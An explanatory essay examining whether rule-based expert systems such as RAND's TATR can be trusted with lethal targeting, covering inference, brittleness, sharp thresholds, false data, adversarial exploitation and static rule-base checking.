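# Can rule-based expert systems be trusted with lethal targeting decisions?

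## How a rule-based expert system recommends a target

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to reach conclusions in a narrow field such as medicine, engine repair or military targeting. Military researchers have built such systems to recommend targets to officers. Written rules also control some air-defence weapons, which can fire without a further human command. Whether anyone should trust rules with such decisions depends a good deal on how a program uses them to choose a target.

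The technique dates from the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules from physicians. In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for similar military programs. These included TRW's Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR) and TATR, the "tactical air target recommender", which the RAND Corporation developed to help Air Force officers choose targets on enemy airfields. *TATR* (Callero, Waterman and Kipps, 1984) includes enough of the program's rules and data for a reader to work through parts of it by hand.

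### Facts, rules and the inference engine

An expert system holds facts about the situation in front of it, for example that the cloud ceiling over an airfield is 3,000 feet. It also holds a rule base, which is the full set of its if-then rules. A third component, the inference engine, finds the rules that apply to the current facts and draws the conclusions. Two of TATR's rules, slightly simplified, show how the pieces fit:

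- If the ceiling is below 3,500 feet or the visibility is below 3 miles, the weather is poor.
- If the weather is poor, policy permits the F-111X/1 against hardened fuel storage.

(The F-111X/1 is a stand-in for a real bomber with a particular load of bombs. RAND invented the performance figures to keep the work unclassified.)

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. A ceiling of 3,000 feet satisfies the weather rule, so the engine adds the fact that the weather is poor. That fact satisfies the policy rule, so the engine adds that policy permits the F-111X/1 against these fuel tanks. The engine stops when no rule adds a new fact. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question of whether policy permits the F-111X/1 against these tanks. It looks for a rule that would establish the permission, finds that the rule depends on the weather, looks for a weather rule, and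 only then looks up the ceiling. Both methods give the same answer here. Forward chaining suits a program that must draw conclusions from a stream of new facts, while backward chaining suits one that has a specific question to answer.

TATR combines elements of forward and backward chaining without strictly following either. RAND wrote it in ROSIE, a programming language with English-like sentences, and grouped the rules into procedures that the program calls in a set order. The program rates every target on every airfield, whether or not the user has shown interest in it, which resembles forward chaining. The policy rules are closer to backward chaining because they answer a yes-or-no question about one weapon and one target.

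For a system that learns from data, developers instead supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs fit them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) classes expert systems as rules-based programming and distinguishes them from machine learning, whose opacity makes it hard to work out when and how a system might fail. In TATR, by contrast, the line between a "very good" target and an "excellent" one is the number 0.25, which anyone who opens the file can find and change.

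A person can read a rule and still not know why it is there. Callero and his co-authors print the 0.25 but give no reason for it. It came from knowledge elicitation, the work of getting specialists to state what they know in a form that a programmer can write as rules. RAND's team held long discussions with Air Force targeting officers ("targeteers"), wrote down their rules of thumb, revised them with the same officers, and then refined the program as selected officers used it. Callero and his colleagues warn that the experts' knowledge may be incomplete or inconsistent. *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting*, an earlier RAND paper (Callero, Gorlin and colleagues, 1981), gave the lack of a standard approach to targeting as one reason for trying an expert system. That is a fair reason to experiment, but it also makes it hard to check whether the rules are right, since there was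 no agreed method to compare them with.

### TATR's data and rules

According to RAND, Air Force planning had four steps: build a file of possible targets, choose among them, match aircraft to the chosen targets, and write the orders. TATR covered only the second step, and only for airfields.

Its database held 80 or more statements about a typical airfield, such as "Let the number of double bay shelters at Afld #1 be 75." Others gave the ceiling and visibility, the size of the fuel tanks, and the chance (0.75) of finding aircraft inside a hardened maintenance shelter. The program treated both the shelter count and the 0.75 as facts, although a count could come from a photograph and the 0.75 is an estimate.

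The database also changes as the war goes on. Officers enter damage reports as intelligence comes in, and these override the program's predictions. Until a planned strike has a report, the program assumes that it took place and did the predicted damage. The second day's recommendations may therefore rely on first-day strikes that did less damage than predicted or never took place.

Once the database is in place, TATR rates about twelve types of target on each airfield, including runways, munitions stores, fuel tanks and aircraft. It labels each one excellent, very good, good or unrecommended. The published rule for aircraft applies only when some are in the open, and the rating depends on what percentage of the airfield's aircraft that is. More than 25% in the open gives "excellent", more than 20% "very good", more than 15% "good", and anything less "unrecommended". For an airfield with 100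 aircraft, the rule gives these results:

| Aircraft in the open | Highest threshold exceeded | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | none | unrecommended |
| 16 | 15% | good |
| 25 | 20% | very good |
| 26 | 25% | excellent |

Each test requires a percentage strictly above its threshold, so exactly 15 percent fails the lowest test and exactly 25 percent fails the highest. A difference of one aircraft, perhaps from a miscount in a photograph, can change the label. The step from 15 to 16 percent matters most, because the program plans attacks against any target rated good or better and drops the rest. The rule uses the share of aircraft that are exposed, not the number, so 6 exposed aircraft out of 20 rate as excellent and 30 out of 200 as unrecommended.

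This rule alone does not fully account for RAND's sample target lists. At three of the four sample airfields, the exposed share is below 15%, so aircraft are unrecommended there. At airfield 3, 25 of 70 aircraft (about 36%) stand in the open, which should make them an excellent target, but the lists leave them out. This is probably because the database marks them as "not vulnerable", meaning that a reasonable number of weapons could not seriously damage them, and TATR checks vulnerability before it rates anything. The printed rule is only part of the ruleset. A person can predict what such a program will recommend by reading its rules, but has to read all those that bear on the case.

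The next step is choosing weapons, which RAND calls "weaponeering". The program looks for combinations of aircraft, bombs and flight tactics that work against each recommended target, then screens them using rules in a policy file. One rule rejects the F-16X if the airfield is more than 400 miles from the aircraft's home base. Others list which weapons may be used against which targets in good or poor weather. By default, the program rejects any combination that no rule permits. *TATR* (Callero, Jamison and Waterman, 1982) describes an earlier version of the program, in which the policy rules also produced a message giving the reason for a rejection, such as an airfield being more than 60 nautical miles away. In that version, users could also set the level of detail in the program's explanations from 1 to 10.

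For each surviving combination, TATR calculates how many aircraft the attack needs to reach a chosen level of expected damage, 0.70 unless the user changes it. In 1982 it picked the combination that needed the fewest aircraft, and by 1984 it picked the one with the fewest expected losses. Somebody at RAND made a value judgment in choosing each criterion, and the program then applied it to every target.

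The program then ranks the airfields by how far the attacks would cut the number of sorties (flights by single aircraft) that each could launch. It works out how many sorties each function of the airfield could support and takes the smallest:

sortie capability = min(aircraft, munitions, fuel, maintenance, ...)

In RAND's example, an airfield has enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, fuel for 100, maintenance for 150, and enough of everything else for at least 140. It can fly only 100, because the fuel runs out first. So an attack that cut the munitions from 120 to 105 would not reduce the total unless it also destroyed aircraft.

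The product is a ranked list. In one sample, airfield 1 comes first: attacks on five targets there would cut its capability over two days from 640 sorties to 238, a reduction of 402. Airfield 3 comes second with a reduction of 18. Adding up the aircraft on the list gives 24 for each airfield, so the second attack costs as much as the first and achieves less than a twentieth of the effect. The list displays the costs, but the ranking takes no account of them. (The 1982 version did: it divided the expected reduction in threat by the number of aircraft needed.)

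### What the user can change

An officer using TATR could change any of this. The menu had options to add airfields to the list or delete them, swap one type of aircraft for another, try a different set of targets and see the projected effect, and edit the data and the rules.

A sample session in RAND's report shows why this mattered. The user first adds airfield 2, which the program had left off its list, and finds that one target there, rated only "good", accounts for the whole reduction of 14 sorties, while two rated "excellent" add nothing. He then tests leaving the munitions stores and fuel tanks out of the attack on airfield 1, and drops both when the reduction falls only from 402 to 387. At airfield 3, one of the three targets accounts for the whole reduction of 18, so he drops the other two. By simple addition, the program's first plan uses 48 aircraft to remove 420 sorties, and the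 user's plan uses 31 to remove 419.

The developers wrote this session as a demonstration, with invented weapon data, so it is not evidence about how officers would perform. Callero and colleagues also note that the ratings reflect considerations other than sorties, and the targets the user dropped may have been worth hitting for those reasons. Still, the program's first list was well short of the best by its own measure, and the user improved it with a few questions. Somebody who accepted that list unchanged would have sent 17 more aircraft for one more sortie.

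The ability to edit the program also creates a risk. RAND separated the user file, which held settings such as the desired level of damage and which officers could adjust freely, from the policy file, which held orders from above on rules of engagement, political and geographical limits, and restrictions on particular weapons. Targeteers had no authority to change the policy file. But the menu entry that opened the data also opened every ruleset in the program, with only a warning that the user must know how to edit files in ROSIE. Military procedure protected the policy rules, and nothing in the published description of the software enforced it. That may be tolerable in a prototype that produces a list for an officer to read, but it would be much less so in a program connected to a launcher.

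### Advice, supervised fire and unsupervised fire

The same kind of if-then rule can be used in systems that give people very different degrees of control over the use of force. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, and force is used only if a person decides to use it. A supervised weapon selects a target and fires unless a person stops it. An unsupervised weapon selects a target and fires with nobody in a position to intervene.

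The United States officially defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). To "engage" a target is to fire at it. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers both supervised and unsupervised fire. A United Nations expert group agreed on a largely similar definition for lethal systems in 2026. Neither definition requires the weapon to learn or even to use a sophisticated computer, and Lundgren and Wood point out that many missile interceptors and even landmines qualify under the American one.

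TATR was a decision-support system. Before any strike, officers would still have to match aircraft to the targets on its list and write the orders, and crews would have to fly the missions. The clearest examples of rules that trigger weapons are in fielded air defences, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds for a decision. Warships with the Aegis combat system store rules of this kind, known as doctrine statements, and the Patriot missile system has both a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. Blanchard and Bruun argue from the Patriot case that whether a system counts as a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon can depend on how its commanders have configured it at the time.

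The distinction matters for trust because an error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian aircraft as a missile attacks unless something intervenes. Human review is a real safeguard when the person has time and independent information, but a weaker one when the system has already determined what the person looks at. TATR, for example, left targets it rated unrecommended off its list, and an officer had to ask to see them.

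### The law, and two kinds of checking

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern any attack, whether a person or a machine proposed it. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, others taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

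TATR's published database bears on these rules only slightly. It has entries for gallons of fuel, tons of munitions, and whether an airfield has nuclear weapons, but none for civilians who work there or houses nearby. The system reflected the rule of distinction in that only military airfields were loaded into it. The policy file could have held a geographical limit or a rule of engagement that protected civilians, but the printed portion deals with range, weather and weapon types. The published calculation could not show that an attack was disproportionate, because it left out expected harm to civilians. This is not a serious fault in a prototype, but it means that a rating of "excellent" carried no legal information, and the officer had to make the whole legal assessment.

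Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system like this meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that it does what is needed in the conditions where people will use it. For the aircraft rule, verification would include entering 25 exposed aircraft out of 100 and confirming that the answer is "very good".

RAND's own report contains a small inconsistency of the kind verification should catch. Its text describes the policy rule on the F-16X as a ban on attacking airfields more than 400 nautical miles from the battle area, but the printed rule measures the distance from the aircraft's home base, in "miles". If the base is 100 miles behind the front, an airfield 350 miles beyond the front is allowed under the text's version and banned under the printed rule. Careful reading can find a mismatch like this, but someone then has to decide which version is the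 specification.

Validation is harder because it depends on facts outside the program. Evaluators would have to establish whether having a quarter of the aircraft in the open really makes a target excellent, whether anyone can count exposed aircraft accurately enough for the thresholds to be meaningful, and whether the aircraft will still be there when the bombers arrive the next day.

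## Why rules drawn from experts fail in unforeseen situations

An expert system that works as intended in every case its designers considered can still give a dangerous answer in a case they missed. Computer scientists call a system brittle if it fails badly and without warning in situations its designers did not foresee. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word to mean that such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign that a case lies outside their competence.

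Brittleness has several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, better rules will not correct a false radar report.

### What experts leave out

An officer who looks at a photograph of an airfield may notice that the fuel trucks have not moved for three days and suspect that the aircraft beside them are dummies. If nobody asks about fuel trucks, that suspicion never becomes a rule. RAND's rounds of revision with targeteers could close some gaps like this in TATR by bringing out what officers knew but had not said. But Callero and colleagues noted a general lack of expertise in fighting modern forces in a large-scale war, the kind TATR was for, and interviews cannot supply experience that no officer has.

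In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that beginners follow rules, while experts see what to do because the situation resembles others they have met. An expert who has to state rules will therefore fall back on the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. In one experiment, they had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

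That result comes from one player, and it shows only that good fast play is possible while conscious calculation is occupied with another task. It does not show that explicit rules could never produce equally good decisions. MYCIN is evidence that they sometimes can. According to McCarthy, when people used it as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. This evidence does not refute the Dreyfuses' weaker claim that experts' stated rules omit part of what they rely on.

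David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, reached a similar view. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that rules obtained by studying people turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". When he looked closely at such programs, he found that they handled a few obvious cases and that their developers had left the rest to future research. He gave few details of these programs, so his claim rests on his experience rather than a survey. He also objected that missile defence might have no expert to interview, and asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

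### Exceptions that nobody listed

In McCarthy's best-known example, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that. He would die from the fluid loss caused by damage to his intestines, as McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture. MYCIN's rules went directly from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what would happen next. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, so McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked.

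A targeting program can fail in the same way. Suppose that its rules recommend attacking a fuel store because it is large, vulnerable and within range, and that the enemy is holding prisoners of war in the next building. Every fact in the database is true and every rule has worked as written, but no rule covers prisoners. Adding a rule about prisoners would not make the program account for refugees who camp there a week later, or for a ceasefire that began at noon.

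McCarthy doubted that if-then rules could hold common-sense knowledge. Everyone knows that colliding objects often make a noise, and people use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one they have heard. An if-then rule ties a fact to one procedure. A rule against attacking vehicles marked as ambulances, for example, would not help the program infer from a line of ambulances that a nearby building had become a hospital.

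Douglas Lenat began the CYC project in 1984 to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. His team wrote down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language, so that other programs could use it when their own rules did not cover a situation. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. When he died in 2023, CYC held tens of millions of statements and the work was still going on. The overrun gives little reason to assume that a targeting program could get common sense from another system, though it does not prove that the task is impossible. Even with a complete CYC, a targeting program would still need someone to report the facts about a particular target, such as the presence of prisoners in the building.

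### Sharp thresholds

In most traditional engineering, small changes in inputs cause small changes in outputs. Parnas pointed out that software has no such guarantee, and that this is one reason engineers find it so hard to verify.

In TATR, a one-foot drop in the cloud ceiling, from 3,500 feet to 3,499, can change the weather rating from good to poor, although no forecaster can predict tomorrow's cloud base to the nearest foot. Policy permits the F-16X/1 against hardened maintenance shelters in good weather but not in poor weather, when the choice is between the F-111X/1 and the F-4X/1.

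The change of aircraft then affects another rule. TATR assumes that an attack on maintenance shelters also destroys some of the aircraft inside. For eight F-16X/1s with an expected damage of 0.74, the printed formula gives:

0.74 × 8 shelters × 0.75 chance of finding aircraft inside × 2 aircraft per shelter ≈ 9 aircraft

But the printed part of this ruleset has entries for the two good-weather options, the F-16X/1 and the F-4X/4, and none for the two poor-weather ones. If no other rule filled the gap, one foot of cloud would remove about nine aircraft from the predicted damage, and the airfield could drop down the list. RAND printed only part of the ruleset, so the full program may well have dealt with this. Someone reading only the weather rule would not think to check whether the poor-weather options were covered.

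Developers can soften a threshold by having the system give graded outputs or flag cases near the line. This works for advice but less well for a weapon, which in the end either fires or does not.

### How the cases multiply

A rule base that depends on *n* yes-or-no conditions has to handle 2ⁿ possible combinations. If an air-defence system checks ten conditions for each track (an object its sensors are following), such as whether it is descending and whether it answers an identification signal, there are 1,024 combinations. Twenty conditions give about a million and thirty give about a billion. At one combination per second, a tester would need 34 years to check the billion.

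This overstates the testing needed, because many combinations cannot occur and some groups of rules are independent. Two independent groups of ten conditions need only 2,048 tests in total, not a million. But this reduction depends on the groups being independent, and the weather and damage rules in TATR appear separate but are linked through the choice of aircraft. Parnas accepted that dividing a program into small modules helps, but in his experience surprises remained because nobody can keep in mind all the conditions that arise when the modules interact.

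The best record of what this means over time comes from XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX computers. McDermott (1981), in *R1* (the program's earlier name), explains that it took a customer's order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fit together. Digital's factories used it regularly from January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

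XCON's success led to a maintenance problem. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 changes a week, in a program with some 19 million pairs of rules that could in principle affect each other. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital designed a new programming language in order to rewrite it.

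Parnas thought that XCON's problem was easy because VAX computers consist of well-understood parts, and that good conventional engineering would have produced a better program. The Middlesex page gives some reason to doubt this, since it says Digital had already tried and failed to write a conventional program. Either way, XCON shows that a large rule base can stay useful if its owner keeps paying to revise it. Digital also had two advantages that an army lacks. It designed the computers itself, so it could learn of changes before they reached customers. And although two to five of every hundred XCON decisions were wrong, a bad configuration generally meant only a delay or a missing part.

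### No warning at the edge

McCarthy describes two ways MYCIN handled cases beyond its knowledge. If a user typed the name of a bacterium missing from the program, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful but safe, because the user knew that the program had no answer. In the cholera case, the bacterium's name was in the program, so the rules ran normally and produced an ordinary-looking recommendation. Some of the specialists McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN would be fit for doctors to use if someone kept its database up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable, because it could not detect its own limitations.

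The problem was common to this type of program. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, placed MYCIN in a middle class of systems that represent experts' knowledge explicitly but do not reason from first principles. They observed that such systems concentrate on a single task and often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge.

TATR rejects any weapon that no policy rule permits, so it also fails to distinguish between a weapon that a commander has forbidden against a target and one that nobody has written a rule about. An officer who sees the rejection may believe that somebody considered the case and decided against the weapon.

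Programmers can make "no rule applies" a separate answer, or reject inputs outside the range that the experts discussed. These checks detect the unknown bacterium but miss the cholera case, where each input is familiar and only the combination is fatal, and the prisoners beside the fuel store, who do not appear in the inputs.

### False facts

Even a perfect set of rules will recommend the wrong target if the facts are wrong. Some false facts come from sensors. A radar may merge two aircraft into one track, or give one the other's identity. Other false facts come from assumptions inside the program. TATR's assumption that unreported strikes took place and did the planned damage is a clear example because we can trace its effects.

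Suppose an airfield has fuel for 100 sorties a day, munitions for 120, and enough of everything else for at least 110. TATR plans a strike that should destroy 75 percent of the munitions, and no report comes back. The program lowers its estimate of the munitions to 30 sorties' worth. Because the scarcest resource sets the limit, it also lowers its estimate of the airfield's capability to 30 sorties, before adding an estimate for overnight repairs. If the bombers in fact turned back, the airfield can still fly 100. But the next day, TATR calculates that another attack could remove 30 sorties at most, so it now ranks the undamaged airfield below one where an attack would remove 40.

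A damage report would correct the error, but the conditions that make an attack fail can also prevent the report. A crew shot down on the way to the target sends none, and the cloud that hid the target from the bombers may also hide it from reconnaissance. TATR could also project several days of attacks in advance, starting each day from the predicted results of the day before, so the same optimistic figure would affect every later day. A safer program would project the results for both 30 and 100 sorties and show the officer whether the choice of target depended on which figure was correct.

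Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of whether a system would still hold a belief if it were false. TATR's estimate fails this test because the database shows the same damage whether or not anyone dropped a bomb. Devitt also imagines a tank crew whose usually reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a target. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence there are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, and the feed's good record seems to justify it, but they would believe the same thing if the street were empty. Past reliability is weak evidence once someone has a motive to tamper with the source.

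### An enemy who learns the rules

An enemy can study a targeting system's rules and exploit them, a problem that a medical system like MYCIN does not face with diseases. Under TATR's rule for exposed aircraft, a base with 15 of its 100 aircraft in the open is rated "unrecommended". If the enemy puts out 14 dummies and the photo interpreters count them as real, the exposed share becomes 29 out of 114, just over 25 percent, and the rating rises to "excellent". Dummies may fool a human targeteer too, but an enemy who knows the rule knows how many to build, and the same trick works every time until someone changes the rule.

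TATR can also fail when the enemy changes its behaviour. For each airfield, the database holds a 0.75 chance of finding aircraft in the maintenance shelters, which an officer can lower if the enemy stops keeping aircraft there. But the printed damage formula does not use that entry. It has its own 0.75 written into the rule, so it would keep predicting nine destroyed aircraft until someone edited the rule as well.

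Parnas considered an extreme case of this problem. The SDI software would have had to recognise missiles and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day. He expected "subtle but fatal errors". In his experience, military software became reliable only through realistic tests and repairs in the field, and programmers even travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to make those repairs. SDI allowed neither, because nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test and the war would be over before anyone could fix a fault.

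Parnas's critics answered that he was claiming too much. *Statement on SDI* (1985), an unsigned draft among McCarthy's computer files, says that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or even 100 million lines of correct code. It cites AT&T's telephone switching program, which had close to 50 million lines and worked. This is a fair reply to the claim that size alone makes reliability impossible, but it does not answer Parnas's point about testing, because a telephone network carries real calls every day and engineers can fix the faults that appear. Even a program with no coding errors can rest on a false assumption about the enemy.

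In another reply, the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed spreading the work over many small computers, so that if one failed, the others would keep running. This protects against a broken computer or a lost satellite, where failures are largely independent. But if all the computers use the same mistaken rule about decoys, they will all make the same mistake.

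### Narrow tasks and holding fire

Most rule-based weapons have a much smaller job than SDI, and keeping that job small is the most practical answer to brittleness. McCarthy accepted part of this argument, as he thought MYCIN's narrow field allowed it to do without predictions.

The legal scholar Charles Trumbull makes a modern version of this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He imagines a drone that detects 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for a target. He would have the commander use it at night, when children are unlikely to be on board, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses park.

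Limits on where and when a weapon operates can do more good than a large improvement in its accuracy. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, the drone would on average attack about 10 of each. With the same vehicles and a single bus, it would attack the bus about one time in ten. But these limits are also rules that somebody wrote with particular situations in mind. If a town evacuates its families by school bus at night, Trumbull's restrictions would have the drone operating while the buses are on the road. Narrowing the task reduces the number of surprises, and it works best where the commander controls what can enter the area, as on a closed test range or a stretch of empty sea.

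The remaining reply is to make the weapon hold fire whenever its rules do not clearly apply. This is often sensible for a planned attack, because there may be another chance to strike the target later. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target in several independent ways but may have to withdraw if it loses contact and has only its own camera left.

Holding fire protects only against cases that the program can recognise as doubtful, so it would not have helped with cholera. It can also be fatal for a ship with a missile inbound. Parnas had seen software that degrades safely succeed only under certain conditions, including that missing a deadline did no lasting harm, which is not true of missile defence.

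In a deliberately crude example of the trade-off, a fast-moving object is approaching a warship, and it is either a missile that will kill 200 sailors or an airliner with 200 people on board. In this example, firing always destroys the object, and a missile always hits if the ship does not fire.

| Chance that the track is a missile | Expected deaths if the ship holds fire | Expected deaths if it fires |
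|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 180 | 20 |

Sailors and passengers are not interchangeable under the law, and a real ship has other options, such as jamming or decoys. Still, neither "fire" nor "hold fire" is the safer default across the whole table. Which is safer depends on how likely the track is to be a missile, and the system has to estimate that from the same sensors and rules that may be wrong.

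## Checking a rule base for gaps, contradictions and forbidden outcomes

The main argument for building a targeting system from rules instead of a learned model is that people can read the rules, trace a decision to the ones that produced it, and look for mistakes before anyone uses the system. Callero and colleagues considered ROSIE's English-like sentences a key feature of TATR because they helped non-programmers understand and verify the program.

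Tracing a single decision is practical even in a very large rule base, because a person needs to follow only the rules that fired. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a companion program to MYCIN that let physicians who disagreed with a diagnosis find and correct the rules that produced it. The chains of rules behind a conclusion also tend to be short, as they were in all five working systems that Preece and Shinghal examined in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994).

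Reading a whole rule base for mistakes is much harder in a program like XCON, which has 19 million pairs of rules, and people are not very good at it even in smaller programs. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (Preece, 2001) describes an experiment in which researchers planted faults in two expert systems for nuclear power and asked groups of developers and specialists to find them. Groups with an automatic checker found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18 percent less time and with half as many false alarms. The groups with a checker found 59 to 69 percent of the faults, so the others must have found roughly a third.

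Whether a program uses a rule can also depend on something not written in the rule, such as the order in which the rules are listed. Preece and Shinghal give an example from a Bell Canada program that diagnosed telephone faults. One rule recommended replacing certain circuit cards if four warning lamps were lit, and another gave slightly different advice if three of those four were lit. When all four were lit, the conditions of both rules were met. The program gave the right advice only because it tried rules in the order they appeared, and its developers had put the more specific rule first. Someone who read only the second rule would have misunderstood when the program would use it.

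With thousands of rules, then, readability helps mostly because it allows another program to do the checking.

### How a static check works

A static check compares the rules with each other without running the system on any case. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Suwa and his co-authors probably wrote the first such checker. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on drug doses.

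Two rules that apply in the same situation conflict if their results are incompatible and are redundant if their results are the same. One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the second has extra conditions, so the first applies whenever the second does. A rule is missing if some situation needs a result and no rule supplies one.

To find these faults, the checker groups the rules that determine the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one course of chemotherapy. For each group, it makes a table of every possible combination of the conditions those rules use and fills in the result each rule would give. A combination with no result is a gap, and one with two different results is a conflict unless one of them comes from a default rule, which ONCOCIN used only when the others failed.

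The published example has seven rules for the dose of the drug Cytoxan. They depend on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and ran the checker to see whether the change had caused errors. It found problems in four of the eight possible combinations of conditions, including one conflict, one redundancy and two gaps. In all four, the blood counts called for a lower dose. The conflict was between a rule that reduced the dose and one that did not.

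A checker may report harmless problems, such as the lack of a rule about pregnant men or a duplicate that makes no difference. Suwa and colleagues regarded only conflicts as certain errors, so their program displayed the table and left an expert to decide. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, reports that regular checks during ONCOCIN's development found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The specialists and programmers also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. The paper does not give the number of errors found, but it is still useful evidence that a checker can prompt experts to supply knowledge they had left out.

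The method required every value in ONCOCIN to be certain, so that each patient fell into exactly one combination of values. An aircraft that is only probably friendly does not fall into exactly one combination, so a designer has to decide how probable "friendly" must be before the rules treat it as a fact.

### Four invented engagement rules

Suppose that a warship's defence program has four rules for an approaching aircraft:

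1. If it is closing fast and does not answer the identification signal, engage.
2. If it answers the identification signal, hold fire.
3. If it is in a civilian air corridor, hold fire.
4. If it is closing fast and answers the identification signal, hold fire.

Each of these looks reasonable. With three yes-or-no conditions, there are eight cases:

| Case | Closing fast | Answers signal | In corridor | Rules that apply | Result |
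|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 2, 3, 4 | hold fire |
| B | yes | yes | no | 2, 4 | hold fire |
| C | yes | no | yes | 1, 3 | contradiction |
| D | yes | no | no | 1 | engage |
| E | no | yes | yes | 2, 3 | hold fire |
| F | no | yes | no | 2 | hold fire |
| G | no | no | yes | 3 | hold fire |
| H | no | no | no | none | gap |

Case C could be an airliner that cannot answer a military signal. Rule 1 calls for firing and rule 3 for holding fire. If the inference engine acts on the first rule that applies, the ship fires unless a programmer moves rule 3 to the top of the list. A commander could give rule 3 priority, but an enemy might then attack along the corridor. The checker can find the contradiction, but it has no basis for weighing the risk of an attack against the risk of shooting down an airliner.

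Case H could be a lost helicopter or a slow drone carrying explosives. No rule covers it, so the outcome depends on the program's default.

Rule 2 subsumes rule 4, which is harmless while both rules give the same result. But suppose the enemy copies the identification signal, and officers change the result of rule 2 to "ask an officer". The result of rule 4 would still be to hold fire against a fast aircraft that answers, so the two rules would contradict each other in the case that worried the officers.

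Circular rules do not show up in a table like this because they form a chain that leads back to its starting point. Lockheed's CHECK program, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, added a test for them. A rule that any aircraft flying with a hostile aircraft is also hostile would be circular. If two aircraft were flying together, a mistaken label on one would spread to the other. If an operator then corrected the first label, the program might restore it because the second aircraft was still marked as hostile.

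The published part of TATR has a gap. Its rule for rating aircraft first tests whether any are exposed, and the rest of the rule, including the default rating of "unrecommended", applies only if some are. An airfield with 1 exposed aircraft out of 100 gets "unrecommended", while an airfield with none gets no rating.

"Unrecommended" is the right answer, and a program that skipped unrated targets would behave correctly. The problem would be more serious if the aircraft had been rated "excellent" yesterday and the enemy had since moved them all under cover, because that rating could remain in the database unless another rule cleared it. The part of the ruleset that RAND did not print may contain such a rule.

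### What checkers found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal ran a more powerful checker, COVER, on five expert systems that developers had tested to their satisfaction and delivered to users. COVER compared pairs of rules and also followed chains of them. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* lists what it found in four of the systems. A NASA program with 170 rules and similar items had 10 suspicious features, and a health-care planning system for the British health service had 66 among its 405 items. The largest system, with 1,060 items, had only 17. Preece and Shinghal suggest that one reason is the health-care system's much greater use of general rules with variables, which leave designers more room for error.

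Many of these features turned out to be real mistakes. The NASA program diagnosed faults in a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. One of its rules required a stabilising system to be off while its gyro was on. That combination could not occur, so the rule could never fire. The rule should have required the system to be on. A similar mistake in a weapon could disable a rule meant to prevent a launch.

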